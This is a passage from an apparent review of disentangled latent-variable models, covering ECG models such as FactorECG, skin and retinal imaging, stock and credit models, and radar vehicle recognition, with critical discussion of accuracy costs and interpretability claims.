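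In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues at Google trained an image generator to preserve the predictions of a medical classifier. They changed the generator's latents one at a time and selected those that affected the prediction most. An ophthalmologist or a radiologist, together with engineers and social scientists, examined the altered images and proposed what each latent represented. The project covered eight prediction tasks on retinal photographs, photographs of the outer eye and chest X-rays.

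The panel recognised known signs of disease, such as types of cataract and an enlarged heart. It also found that the classifier for low haemoglobin responded to eye make-up, and that underexposed X-rays were more likely to be classified as abnormal. These findings are useful, and a heatmap over the eyelid could not have distinguished make-up from a change in the skin. However, the panel's job was to form hypotheses for later research, so its interpretations do not measure understanding. The generator is also separate from the classifier, so the explanation is post-hoc.

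Experts can't always name what a latent represents. *Multi-omic analysis of deep learning-derived phenotypes*, a study of retinal images, moved each latent by four standard deviations in both directions. Many of these traversals produced only diffuse changes in brightness that were hard to interpret biologically or clinically. Such latents may still carry information about disease, because an autoencoder can pick up patterns that people don't see. Leaving them out would make the model easier to interpret but might make it less accurate.

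In *An explainable deep learning framework for biosensing data interpretation in biomedical engineering*, six board-certified clinicians from cardiology and critical care classified 50 cases under two conditions, one of which showed only the model's raw predictions. They commented favourably on plots of how a patient's latents changed over time. Sharp changes often coincided with events such as the start of an arrhythmia, and several clinicians felt the plots helped them tell stable patients from deteriorating ones. These comments are evidence of perceived understanding, and they concern the shape of the whole trajectory, which a clinician can follow without knowing what any single latent means.

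Two queries on arXiv and one on PubMed Central in late 2026 found no controlled trial of disentangled latents with clinicians or other experts. The search did not cover the wider web, so such a trial may exist. Sierra-Botero and colleagues' 2024 review of interpretability techniques for healthcare recommends the slider task, but it cites only the tests on shapes, curves and digits. To show that disentanglement improves medical decisions, a trial would have to compare the diagnoses doctors make when given disentangled latents, entangled latents from an equally accurate model, or the risk score alone.

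## Medical studies on electrocardiograms and images

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A standard recording lasts ten seconds and has twelve leads, which show the activity from different angles. A normal heartbeat starts with a small P wave as the upper chambers activate. A tall, narrow QRS complex follows as the main pumping chambers activate, and then a broader T wave as they recover. Cardiologists describe heartbeats by the height, width and spacing of these waves. The ECG is therefore a favourable test for disentangled prediction, because a latent variable that tracks one of these measurements can be described in terms cardiologists already use.

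Most of the ECG models below use a median beat instead of the whole recording. Software lines up the heartbeats and takes the median voltage at each moment, which produces one clean, typical beat. The median beat makes the shape easier to encode in a few latents, but it removes differences between beats, such as an irregular rhythm.

### FactorECG

In 2022, a team at the University Medical Center Utrecht introduced FactorECG, a β-VAE trained without labels on median beats from 1.1 million ECGs. Of its 32 latents, 21 carry information about the heartbeat. *Variational auto-encoders improve explainability over currently employed heatmap methods* (van de Leur, Hassink and van Es, 2022) describes a two-stage pipeline like the one for moles in the section on methods. Its head is a standard statistical model such as logistic regression, and traversals show how each latent changes the shape of the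 heartbeat.

One latent had a correlation of 0.96 with heart rate. A median beat can reflect heart rate, even though it is a single beat, because the T wave of the previous beat appears at the edge of the picture when the heart is fast. Other matches were much weaker. The latent that best matched QRS duration had an absolute correlation of only 0.47 with it, so it accounted for about 22% of the variation.

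The developers compared FactorECG with a black-box network on three tasks. The table gives the AUC, which for the first task is an average over the diagnoses.

| Task | Prediction head | FactorECG | Black-box network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ECG diagnoses | Logistic regression | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Weak pumping (ejection fraction below 35%) | Boosted trees | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Death within one year | Boosted trees | 0.76 | 0.75 |

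The ejection fraction is the share of blood in the left ventricle that the heart pumps out with each beat. The developers concluded that their method was explainable and about as accurate as a black box, but only the first task used a head that people can read. For the other two, they chose boosted trees to get the best performance and estimated each latent's contribution with SHAP, a post-hoc method. The close results on these two tasks suggest that the latents keep most of the information the network uses, but not that an interpretable model can use it. The black-box network also received median beats, so the comparison doesn't measure any accuracy lost by discarding the rest of the ten-second recording.

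On the first task, FactorECG did worse than the network at recognising low QRS voltage and a thickened left ventricle. Both diagnoses depend on the height of the R wave, the main upward spike of the QRS complex, which the VAE did not always reproduce correctly. The VAE also reconstructed some rare patterns poorly. The correlation between original and reconstructed beats averaged 0.90, but only 0.62 to 0.70 for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, and for signs of an acute heart attack. Training without labels gives no extra weight to rare patterns that are dangerous.

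The method revealed a possible problem with the data. One important predictor of weak pumping was a raised line between the QRS complex and the T wave, which can indicate an acute heart attack. Patients with heart attacks are common in large hospitals but not among the healthy people a screening programme would test, so the model might do worse in screening. As with asthma in the pneumonia case, a real pattern in the hospital's data could be misleading elsewhere.

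### A dispute about explainability

Van de Leur, Hassink and van Es were replying to a letter from Higaki and Yamaguchi, who doubted that FactorECG had improved explainability. Higaki and Yamaguchi pointed out that the developers had compared the two models' accuracy but not how well anyone could understand them. They also questioned the need for latents. If the important latents mostly reflect familiar measurements, such as the width of the QRS complex, developers could train boosted trees on those measurements directly. And a traversal shows how the decoder draws a heartbeat but doesn't explain why a patient's heart pumps weakly.

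In response to the second point, Van de Leur and colleagues reported that the standard measurements alone did not predict as well as the latents, citing their study of dangerous heart rhythms in patients with an enlarged heart. This is a good reason to use the latents, but it also makes them harder to explain. If the latents are more accurate, at least some of the advantage must come from patterns that the standard measurements do not capture, and those patterns are the least likely to have names.

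On the first point, they argued that heatmaps have three weaknesses that FactorECG avoids:

- Heatmaps can be unreliable, while a trained encoder always gives the same latents for the same ECG.
- A heatmap shows only where the important part of the ECG is, not whether the network used its height, shape or timing.
- Nobody can inspect every heatmap in a large dataset, so researchers may pick examples that confirm what they expect. A regression has one set of weights for all patients.

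These advantages are real, but they follow from the method's design. The reply includes no test of whether cardiologists understand FactorECG better than heatmaps, so Higaki and Yamaguchi's first objection remains unanswered.

Later work has strengthened the case against heatmaps for ECGs. *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, including van de Leur and van Es, 2026) found that common heatmap methods had limited reliability, gave unstable results across versions of a model and depended only partly on what the model had learned. But the failure of heatmaps does not show that people understand latents.

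Both sides agreed that it would be more interesting to relate the latents to genetics or heart scans than to standard ECG measurements. *Unsupervised feature extraction using deep learning empowers discovery of genetic determinants* relates the latents of another ECG VAE to genetics, and a latent can be useful for this even if it has no name.

### More capacity, more latents

Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) tested accuracy more thoroughly in *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*. They used almost 1.2 million ECGs from about 190,000 patients at a Boston hospital to predict each patient's age and sex and whether the patient would die within five years. No patient's recordings appeared in both the training and the test data.

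They trained four VAEs on median beats with Burgess and colleagues' rising-capacity objective, each with a different final capacity. They then fitted a linear head and a small neural network on top of each encoder. The table gives the linear head's result first and the neural head's second. Results are the average error in years for age (lower is better) and the AUC for sex and death.

| Capacity | Informative latents | Age error | Sex | Death |
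|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 nats | 18 | 10.85 / 9.71 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.75 / 0.79 |
| 50 nats | 23 | 10.49 / 9.29 | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.79 |
| 100 nats | 29 | 10.17 / 8.93 | 0.82 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.80 |
| 200 nats | 51 | 10.07 / 8.52 | 0.84 / 0.90 | 0.77 / 0.81 |

Both heads improved as capacity rose. Even the smallest model reproduced the heartbeats with a median correlation of 0.98, but it missed details such as the exact height of the QRS peaks and the shape of some T waves. These details hardly affect the correlation, yet they evidently help with prediction. Reconstruction quality is therefore a poor way to judge whether an encoder has kept enough information.

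The neural network with 18 latents was more accurate than the linear head with 51 on all three tasks. For age, the gap between the two heads widened from 1.14 years with 18 latents to 1.55 years with 51, so the neural network gained more from the added information. The larger model is also harder to interpret, since a doctor would have to learn the meaning of 51 latents instead of 18.

### Where the accuracy goes

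Patlatzoglou and colleagues then trained a larger encoder, with 80 latents and about 250 nats, on the Boston data and 2.2 million ECGs from Brazil. They compared models built on this encoder with a ResNet, a deep network often used as the black-box standard for ECGs. All results in the table come from Boston patients.

| Input | Model | Age error (years) | Sex (AUC) | Death (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
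| Ten-second recording | ResNet | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Median beat | ResNet | 7.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Median beat rebuilt by the VAE | ResNet | 8.33 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 80 latents | Neural head | 8.38 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 80 latents | Linear head | 10.04 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 80 latents | SCAN | 10.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

(SCAN is an additional method for explaining the latents.)

This is essentially the comparison of three models described in the section on theory, with one more step at the start. Subtracting the rows gives the cost of each decision:

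| Decision | Age error | Sex | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one median beat | +0.10 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Compress it to 80 latents | +0.78 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Require a linear head | +1.66 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Total | +2.54 | −0.10 | −0.11 |

Reducing the electrocardiogram to a median beat barely affects predictions of age and sex but worsens predictions of death, perhaps because it removes irregular rhythms and other changes between beats that are signs of disease. Compression reduces performance more. The ResNet did about as well on the rebuilt beats as the neural head did on the latents, so this loss comes from information that the encoder discards, not from using latents instead of waveforms.

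The linear head reduces performance more than any other step for every outcome. Patlatzoglou and colleagues take this as a sign that the latents are still entangled. That may be right, but the gap does not prove it, because a linear head can also fail on perfectly disentangled latents, for example if both very slow and very fast heart rates raise the risk of death. The study did not include an additive model, which could capture such relationships and still be interpretable. The losses of 0.07 and 0.05 are therefore better understood as specific to a linear head, since another interpretable head could lose less.

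### Why FactorECG seemed to cost nothing

The apparent contradiction between these losses and the FactorECG results comes mostly from what each team compared. For weak pumping and death within a year, the FactorECG team compared a network on median beats with boosted trees on latents. The equivalent step in the Boston study, compression with a flexible head, lowered AUC by only 0.02 to 0.03. FactorECG's differences of 0.01 in either direction are close to this, given that the hospitals, networks and outcomes were different.

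FactorECG's logistic regression is harder to reconcile with the Boston results, because it lost only 0.02 compared with a network on the same median beats, while the linear heads in Boston lost 0.09 for sex and 0.08 for death. The type of outcome probably explains much of the difference. Doctors define many standard ECG diagnoses by visible features of the heartbeat. A fast heart rate, for instance, is itself a diagnosis, and FactorECG has a latent that follows heart rate almost perfectly. Sex and the risk of death aren't defined by such features, so a model may need to combine many weak signs to predict them. If so, interpretable heads lose the most performance on outcomes that doctors can't already read from the ECG, where a deep network's predictions would give them new information.

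In *ECG Latent Feature Extraction with Autoencoders for Downstream Prediction Tasks*, Harvey, Shomaji and colleagues compressed about a million ECGs into 30 latent variables each, then used boosted trees, a flexible classifier, to predict an ejection fraction of 35% or less. Their best model, which also used standard ECG measurements, had an AUC of 0.901, close to the 0.909 of a black-box deep network trained on full ten-second recordings.

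The apparent loss of accuracy is less than 0.01, but the best model lacked most of what might make it interpretable. Its encoder was trained without the KL penalty, so nothing encouraged separate latents, and its head was a set of boosted trees. Harvey and colleagues mainly wanted to use fewer labelled ECGs, and they report that their method retains its performance with less training data and avoids overfitting. That could be valuable for rare diseases even if nobody can interpret the latents.

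### What the encoder discards

The Boston encoder reproduced median beats almost perfectly by the usual measures, with an average error of 0.006 millivolts, but a ResNet still extracted useful information from the missing details. According to Patlatzoglou and colleagues, these include small, rapid fluctuations, which often come from muscle activity, and possibly the sharp spikes that a pacemaker produces.

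It is unclear whether a model should use such details. A pacemaker spike is relevant to a patient's health, but muscle activity might reflect either frailty or just the way a particular clinic records ECGs. In the second case, the encoder would have removed a shortcut, and the lower score on Boston patients would overstate the loss in performance at other hospitals. Testing all the models at a second hospital could help settle this, since a shortcut should be less useful there. The Brazilian ECGs could in principle have served this purpose, but the team used them only to train the encoder.

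The team tested how much the predictions depend on the missing details. A ResNet trained on original beats performed about 9% worse on average on rebuilt beats, and its predictions for the two versions had a correlation of 0.85. A ResNet trained on rebuilt beats performed about equally well on both versions, with a correlation of 0.98. The second network is clearly more stable, but only against the removal of details that were absent from its training data. The test doesn't show that it would also be more stable with a different machine or a badly placed electrode.

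### Drawing a typical heartbeat for a given age

The weights of a linear head show how each latent affects a prediction, but a doctor may also want to see how the whole heartbeat typically changes with age. A linear head can't show this because many different sets of latents give the same predicted age. Patlatzoglou and colleagues therefore adapted SCAN (symbol-concept association network), which Higgins and colleagues had developed for images.

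SCAN is a second VAE that encodes and decodes labels instead of heartbeats. Its encoder takes a label y, such as an age of 80, and gives a range for each latent. Its decoder predicts the label from the latents. The original ECG encoder stays fixed, and training maximises:

average log p(y|z) − β KL(q(z|y) ‖ p(z)) − λ KL(q(z|x) ‖ q(z|y))

The first two terms are those of an ordinary β-VAE, applied to labels. The third is new, and is large when the range SCAN gives for a label does not cover the latents of an ECG x with that label. Suppose the ECGs of 80-year-olds nearly all have values around 1.5 on one latent, but are spread out like everyone else's on another. For an age of 80, SCAN should then give the standard bell curve for the second latent and a narrow range around 1.5 for the first, which marks the first as relevant to age.

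The combined system, VAE-SCAN, predicts age by using the ECG encoder to turn a heartbeat into latents and SCAN's decoder to turn these into an age. To illustrate an age, it uses SCAN's encoder to turn the age into latents and the ECG decoder to generate the matching heartbeat.

The drawings agreed with medical knowledge. With age, the delay between the P wave and the QRS complex grew longer, the QRS complex became wider and lower, and the T wave inverted in some leads. Wider QRS complexes, flat or inverted T waves and missing P waves were associated with a higher risk of death. This agreement is reassuring about the latents, but as in the pneumonia case, a misleading pattern that fits medical opinion would also pass the check.

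It is also unclear how well the drawings explain an individual prediction. SCAN's decoder is a neural network with two hidden layers, so its calculation is no easier to follow than the neural head's. Patlatzoglou and colleagues classify SCAN as a "white box" because it links labels and latents in both directions. The linear head is more interpretable by the stricter standard that a person can follow the model's computation, and it was also more accurate on all three tasks. A developer could use the linear head for predictions and SCAN only for the drawings, but the drawings would then describe typical patients, not the model making the predictions.

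### One latent for the label

*Explainable ECG analysis by explicit information disentanglement with VAEs*, by Van der Valk, Atsma and colleagues, differs from all of these studies by also training the encoder on the outcome to be predicted. The outcome was how well the left ventricle works, which doctors had graded from heart scans as normal or as mildly, moderately or severely impaired. The data came from patients in Leiden with acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. About 34,000 of their ECGs had a grade and another 120,000 did not.

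The encoder produces 600 latents and reserves one for the grade. A single linear layer predicts the grade from that latent alone. As in the earlier method for labels such as "wears glasses", training also uses an adversary, a separate network that should fail to predict the grade from the other 599 latents.

After training, the developer can change only the reserved latent for a patient's heartbeat and decode the result to show how the heartbeat might look if the patient's heart were stronger or weaker. For one patient with mild impairment, this changed the T wave and the Q wave, a small dip before the main spike. A deep Q wave is a known sign of an earlier heart attack.

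Forcing the prediction through one latent only slightly reduced performance. In cross-validation, the AUC for separating the two worse grades from the two better ones was 0.868, compared with 0.873 when the prediction could use all 600 latents. The table shows results on the test set. The second model is a reimplementation of the FactorECG approach, and the third is principal component analysis, a simple linear compression method.

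| Model | Latents used for prediction | AUC | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided latents | 1 | 0.832 | 2.24 |
| FactorECG approach | 32 | 0.790 | 32.8 |
| Principal components | 600 | 0.815 | 0.356 |

The comparison favours the new method, since only its encoder had seen the grades during training. The FactorECG approach also used a linear head and far fewer ECGs than the original. It did worse even than the principal components, so a VAE does not necessarily produce better features for prediction than a much older method. Without a separately designed black-box network trained on the same data, the study cannot show the full loss of accuracy.

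The model performed best without the KL penalty. Applying the penalty to the reserved latent with a weight of only 0.1 reduced the AUC from 0.868 to 0.811, and a weight of 0.5 reduced it to 0.501, no better than guessing. The penalty probably pushed the reserved latent close to pure noise. The structure in this model therefore comes from the labels, not from the pressure towards simple, independent latents that defines a β-VAE.

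The adversary largely failed to remove information about the grade from the other 599 latents. A linear classifier could still predict the grade from them with an AUC of 0.857, almost as well as from the reserved latent, compared with 0.853 without the adversary. When the developer changes the reserved latent, the other latents still contain information about the original grade, so the what-if picture may leave out part of what distinguishes a strong heart from a weak one.

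The reserved latent also combines every sign the model uses, including the Q wave, the T wave and the width of the QRS complex, into one number that is practically the prediction itself, so it isn't disentangled in the sense a cardiologist might want. A traversal shows these signs changing together but not how much each contributes. FactorECG's separate weights come closer to showing that. Dividing the latents by label protects accuracy, but the explanation then comes almost entirely from the traversal images instead of the prediction head.

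### Skin photographs

Standard measurements like the width of the QRS complex are less common for images, so the results are harder to interpret. In *Learning Interpretable Disentangled Representations using Adversarial VAEs*, Sarhan, Eslami and colleagues (2019) trained encoders on about 10,000 photographs of seven types of skin lesion. They added a GAN-style discriminator to the β-TCVAE to penalize blurry images from the decoder. They then trained a neural head on a tenth of the labels.

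| Encoder | MIG for shape and size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.027 | 67.9% |
| β-TCVAE | 0.035 | 68.6% |
| β-TCVAE with discriminator | 0.092 | 70.0% |

The MIG score covers the size, orientation and elongation of the lesion, which the team measured from outlines available for a separate set of 2,000 images. The new method more than doubled the β-TCVAE's score, but 0.092 is still very low on a scale that ends at 1. The accuracies are also less impressive than they look, because ordinary moles make up about two thirds of the photographs and a model that always answered "mole" would be right about 67% of the time. The experiment shows that better disentanglement and slightly better accuracy can occur together, but both were too low to be of much use to a dermatologist.

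Klein and colleagues applied the pipeline described in the methods section to a later collection of skin photographs with nine diagnostic categories. Their encoder had separate latents for lesion size, lesion colour and the brightness of the surrounding skin. The model misclassified one photograph of a harmless mole as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The heatmap was spread almost evenly over the image and did not show why. Estimates of each latent's contribution suggested that skin brightness and lesion size were the main causes of the error.

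This is more useful than the heatmap, because a developer can check whether the model makes the same mistake with other large moles on light skin. But it is a single example, and the contributions are post-hoc estimates, since the head was a neural network. Klein and colleagues leave experts to decide whether brightness and size are shortcuts or legitimate signs. Because the model confused a harmless mole with a cancer, they judge it not ready for clinical use.

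Ten latents may also have been too few for the encoder to describe a colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels. Klein and colleagues warn that the latents may not encode small local features, or that the decoder may draw these features too badly for them to be visible in the traversals. In the second case, the model could use a feature that the traversals don't reveal. Their heatmaps for individual latents are meant as a safeguard, because they do not rely on the decoder.

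### Retinal scans and digits

Klein and colleagues' model distinguished healthy eyes from eyes with one of three diseases in retinal scans. It seemed to rely on the outer retina, not on the trimmed edges that the heatmap had highlighted. In their main example, a healthy eye, the flatness of the retina counted in favour of both "healthy" and diabetic macular oedema, a swelling caused by diabetes, and against the other two diseases. This makes medical sense, because those two diseases deform the outer retina.

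A developer who trusted the heatmap might have cropped the edges of all the scans to remove the supposed shortcut. According to Klein and colleagues, this could have reduced the model's performance without solving a real problem. As with the skin photographs, though, the finding is based on the researchers' own reading of selected images.

In their experiment with coloured digits, Klein and colleagues removed a factor from the original dataset, which put the digit in one of several fixed positions. They did so because the latents of a β-VAE vary continuously and could not separate a factor that jumps between values. This limit also matters in medicine, where many properties are discrete, such as whether a patient has a pacemaker.

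### Tests in clinical use

None of these studies used its model in patient care. The ECG teams tested their predictions on stored recordings with known outcomes, and the image teams used public collections of photographs and scans. The Utrecht team has put its encoder online for other researchers and has used the latents to predict dangerous heart rhythms and the success of a type of pacemaker treatment. Predicting these outcomes does not show that the model would change a doctor's decision.

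Clinicians had only a small part in judging the explanations. Van der Valk and colleagues asked one interventional cardiologist to inspect their what-if pictures. The cardiologist recognised several known signs of a weak heart, including some that are usually too subtle to judge from a single ECG, and found the pictures helpful as context. The team calls the work a proof of concept. They excluded irregular heartbeats, so the method may not suit patients with rhythm disorders.

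Other AI models for ECGs have gone further than those described here. Patlatzoglou and colleagues cite a 2024 randomised trial in which alerts from one of these other systems reduced deaths. Given the losses they measured, they suggest that where accuracy matters most, it may be better to require rigorous validation than an interpretable model.

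## Studies in finance and defence

Factors are harder to name in financial data than in ECGs, where cardiologists had already named the parts of a heartbeat, because a stock price reacts to many influences at once and nobody can observe the true factors behind it. Radar images of military vehicles have factors with obvious names, such as vehicle type and viewing angle, but people find the images hard to read.

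### A factor without a name

Whitney's stock-market latent from the first section combines the public mood, consumer confidence and the outlook for US interest rates. Suppose these three always move together in the data and prices respond only to their sum. A single latent for the sum then captures everything that can be learned from the data, and no method could split it into three without outside information. But an analyst who sees the latent change can't tell which of the three is responsible, and might want to respond differently to each.

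Whitney argues that disentanglement helps interpretability mainly in areas like vision and hearing, where people are good at working out what produced the data. As an extreme example, he imagines videos in which each pixel's hue changes by an amount that depends on the length of the Arabic name of the object it shows. The most disentangled representation would follow this rule exactly, but most people would find a table of English object names and colour changes easier to understand. The factors behind stock prices may be similarly unlike the categories analysts use.

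### Separating the market from the company

One way to avoid the naming problem is to decide in advance what to separate. In the capital asset pricing model, a simple, widely known theory of stock returns, a stock's beta describes how strongly it follows the market. If the market gains 2%, a stock with a beta of 1.5 gains about 3% on average, ignoring the interest on safe investments. Hadad, Wolf and Shahar (2017), in *Two-Step Disentanglement for Financial Data*, tried to store market movements in one code of 20 numbers and everything specific to the stock in another of 50.

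The input was a US stock's daily returns over the first 50 trading days of a quarter, together with the market's returns on the same days. Training had two steps:

1. A network learned to recognise which of the 136 quarters from 1976 to 2009 an example came from. All stocks in a quarter share the same market, so this network's encoder supplied the market code.
2. With the first encoder fixed, a second encoder and a decoder learned to rebuild the input from both codes. An adversary tried to guess the quarter from the second code, and the encoder learned to make it fail.

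The team tested the codes on data from 2010 to 2016, which came after the training data. Logistic regression on the stock code sorted stocks into four classes of beta with 35% accuracy, compared with 26% for the market code and 25% for guessing. For volatility (the size of price swings) over the next five days, the stock code reached 39% and the market code 26%. The information was in the intended code, but predictions this weak have little practical use. On simulated stocks that followed the pricing model exactly, the stock code had identified beta with 64% accuracy.

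Logistic regression on the raw returns also reached only 26% for beta, but this is a weak baseline because beta depends on products of the stock's and the market's returns, which a linear model cannot compute. The study did not include a comparison with an ordinary regression of the stock's returns on the market's, which an analyst could use to estimate beta from the same 50 days. Hadad and colleagues say their codes seemed more interpretable than those of an earlier method, but they did not ask anyone to interpret the codes of real stocks.

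In *ADD*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to Chinese stocks. They trained the model on data from 2007 to 2013, chose settings using 2014 and 2015, and tested it on 2016 to 2019. The input covered 60 days of prices and trading volumes. One encoder produced a code for predicting the market's direction (up, steady or down), and another produced a code for predicting each stock's excess return, which is its return minus the market average. They also trained adversaries to predict each outcome from the other encoder's code.

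The table compares this model with a GRU, a standard network for sequences. The middle column gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual excess returns, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Model | Excess return | Market direction |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.1353 | 42.56% |
| Hadad and colleagues' method | 0.1375 | 42.67% |
| Tang and colleagues, separation only | 0.1396 | 44.51% |
| Tang and colleagues, full model | 0.1480 | 46.35% |

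Separation alone accounted for about a third of the improvement over the GRU in predicting excess returns and half in predicting market direction. The rest came from repeated retraining, in which each new model learned partly from the previous one, and from artificial examples that combined the market code of one day with the stock code of another. Creating these examples requires separate codes, so separation may also have helped indirectly. But the differences are small, and the results don't include the variation across repeated runs.

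Tang and colleagues also measured leakage by having the adversary predict excess returns from the market code. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.0306, about half that of the earlier method. However, the encoder had been trained to defeat this particular adversary. In the Leiden ECG model, a new classifier recovered nearly all the information that an adversary was supposed to have removed, and the same could happen here.

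In both studies, only the codes as a whole have names. An investor could learn that a forecast comes from the company-specific code, but not which aspects of the company matter.

*Discovering Predictable Latent Factors for Time Series Forecasting* (2023) used general-purpose penalties instead, on stocks from the Chinese CSI 100 index. The FactorVAE penalty gave the best forecasts, but the team chose a higher β because it takes less computing. The team compared the penalties on forecasts, not on the meaning of the latents.

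### Factors that change their meaning

A factor can keep its predictive value for years and still change its meaning. Kang (2026), in *The Limits of Complexity*, checked this for Korean stocks by applying independent component analysis to the net purchases of foreign, institutional and individual investors. Kang expected the main component to reflect global economic risk. It hardly correlated with the exchange rate or with a standard measure of market fear, and its closest match varied from year to year:

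| Year | Closest match of the main component | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Market return | 0.57 |
| 2021 | Company earnings | −0.50 |
| 2022 | Market return | 0.69 |
| 2023 | Market return | 0.73 |
| 2024 | Market return | −0.61 |

The reversal in 2024 might be easy to correct. Independent component analysis leaves the sign of each component arbitrary, so a developer could flip the component whenever it moves opposite to the market. Without this correction, a prediction head trained on data from 2020 to 2022 would apply its weight in the wrong direction in 2024. Flipping the sign would not fix the problem in 2021, when the component matched something other than the market.

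A strategy that traded on this component lost 5.1% over the whole period, while one that simply ranked stocks by investors' purchases relative to company size gained 272.6%. The component describes the whole market and the ranking distinguishes individual stocks, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure how much performance is lost by using independent factors.

The results also depend on the form of the data. In *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (2026), several latents lined up with sectors such as real estate and health care when the model used log prices, but the match was weak when it used returns. Even with log prices, technology and industrial companies were spread over several latents.

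Alouadi and Lehalle (2026), in *The Fundamental Structure of Risk*, sought stability by computing the latents from company characteristics, such as size, valuation and debt, instead of past returns. They used 239 large US companies and tested the model on data from 2022 to 2024. They report that the factors had recognisable sector themes that remained stable as market conditions changed, and that forecasts of how stocks move together were competitive with those of other methods, though not always better. But the characteristics change slowly and include each company's sector and industry, so some of this stability and some of the sector themes come directly from the inputs.

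*HireVAE* (2023) uses a different decoder for each type of market to allow for changing relationships. The same latent can then affect returns differently in each type, so anyone naming it would have to check the name separately for each one.

### Analysts' opinions as concepts

Kim, Jeong and Jang (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns*, used labels to train a concept bottleneck model, in which each number in the bottleneck layer stands for a named concept. The model first predicts nine measures of analysts' opinions, such as forecast earnings per share, from data on companies and the economy. A linear layer then combines the nine predictions into an expected return. The data cover 4,683 US companies from 1994 to 2023, and for each test the model was trained only on earlier years.

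For returns over a year, the model had an R² of 10.46%, compared with 7.63% for the same network trained without the analyst measures. It also beat that network at every weight the team tried for the concept labels. This is the best evidence in finance that named concepts can improve predictions. But the comparison network has the same bottleneck of nine numbers and the same linear head, so the result doesn't show whether a less restricted black box would do better.

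The model's numbers also match the measures they are named after less closely than the names suggest. At the highest weight on the labels, the number for earnings per share had an R² of 71% with the analysts' forecasts, but the average over all nine measures was 24%. The number for changes in recommendations did worse than a constant guess of zero. The most accurate return forecasts came from a lower weight, where the average match was even worse. An investor who takes such a number to mean "analysts have become more optimistic" may be misled, just as leakage misled the dermatologist in the mole example.

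### Latents as reasons for refusing credit

In *DTD-VAE*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) report large gains in predicting loan defaults. Their VAE is meant to separate credit risk from customers' general preferences. It models how latents depend on earlier latents, and its decoder combines several small networks with separate weights for each latent. On six public datasets, its AUC ranged from 0.727 to 0.822 and exceeded the best competitor's by 0.032 to 0.049.

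The evaluation is less convincing than these numbers suggest. The paper warns that a recession can change credit data abruptly, but the team split the data at random, so training and test loans came from the same periods. One dataset covers a single quarter of 2017. The low scores of some baselines also suggest a problem with how the team trained or evaluated them. On a dataset with 14 good borrowers for every bad one, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.504 and boosted trees about 0.54, while the new model had 0.787.

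Guo and colleagues claim that each latent corresponds to an interpretable feature of the data. They support this with heatmaps of the decoder's weights and pictures of generated samples, but they do not report a disentanglement score or name the latents. The full model, which uses a neural network as its prediction head, reached an AUC of 0.745 on the Lending Club loans. When the team added the VAE's output to logistic regression instead, the AUC was 0.670.

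A US lender must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, and a latent could supply one only if its name were true of that applicant. Suppose a latent is the average of an applicant's card balances and missed payments, both measured in standard units. One applicant has high balances (2) and average missed payments (0), and another has the reverse. Both have a latent value of 1, so the prediction head raises their predicted risk by the same amount. If the lender calls the latent "high card balances", the reason is correct for the first applicant but false for the second.

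The lender could trace the latent back to the original fields for each applicant, but this would be a post-hoc explanation of the encoder. An additive model on the same fields would give the reasons directly. Latents are therefore more promising for raw records, such as years of bank transactions, that have no ready-made fields.

Mancisidor, Kampffmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *Segment-Based Credit Scoring Using Latent Clusters in the Variational Autoencoder*, found that the latent representations of bank customers formed clusters with very different levels of risk. This may help a bank build a better model for each cluster, but telling a customer that they resemble others who default is hardly more specific than telling them that their score is too low.

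### Payment fraud

A search of arXiv in late 2026 for fraud models published since 2024 found none with disentangled latents, though it could have missed some. The closest work learns compact codes for transactions without trying to give each number in a code a meaning. *CARTA* (2026) turns each card transaction into 16 numbers. A linear classifier trained on these numbers with 1% of the fraud labels did better than one trained on the raw features with all the labels. In *Temporal Contrastive Transformer for Financial Crime Detection*, Butvinik, Marcus and Tal (2026) of the software company NICE Actimize found it hard to improve on features designed by experts, and they say their codes are not yet ready for production.

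Investigators may be able to understand a fraud alert without latent variables. *FRAUDGUESS* (2025) reports that three to five of more than 400 existing features are generally enough to detect fraud. The system found three unusual transaction patterns, and experts at a financial institution later confirmed two of them as fraudulent or highly suspicious.

### Recognising vehicles in radar images

Synthetic aperture radar sends radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and builds an image from the echoes. It works at night and through cloud, but a vehicle's appearance depends heavily on the viewing angle. Much of the open research uses MSTAR, a collection of radar images of ten types of military ground vehicle, taken from all directions at 15° and 17° above the horizontal.

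According to *Rollable Latent Space for Azimuth Invariant SAR Target Recognition* (2018), researchers usually train on all the images from 17°, which is unrealistic because an army may have only a few images of an opponent's vehicle, all from similar directions. The paper proposes dividing the latents into a part for the viewing direction and a part for the vehicle's identity, and using only the second for recognition.

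Wen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Pose Discrepancy Spatial Transformer Based Feature Disentangling*, train a model on a limited range of angles to recognise vehicles from any angle. The model also separates the angle from the vehicle's identity, so that each can be varied independently in the reconstructed image. The abstract reports higher accuracy on MSTAR than other methods, but doesn't state by how much.

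Such a gain would show that the classifier is more robust, but would not explain its decisions. Suppose a classifier trained on front views recognises 95% of vehicles from the front and 60% from behind, and separating the angle raises the second figure to 85%. The classifier is more useful, but an analyst still doesn't know whether it recognised a tank by its turret, its outline or the ground around it. If all the training images of one vehicle came from the same field, the classifier could learn to identify that vehicle by the texture of the ground, and removing the viewing angle would not prevent this. Both papers concern changes of angle, so they are not evidence that the methods would work on new terrain or with a different radar.

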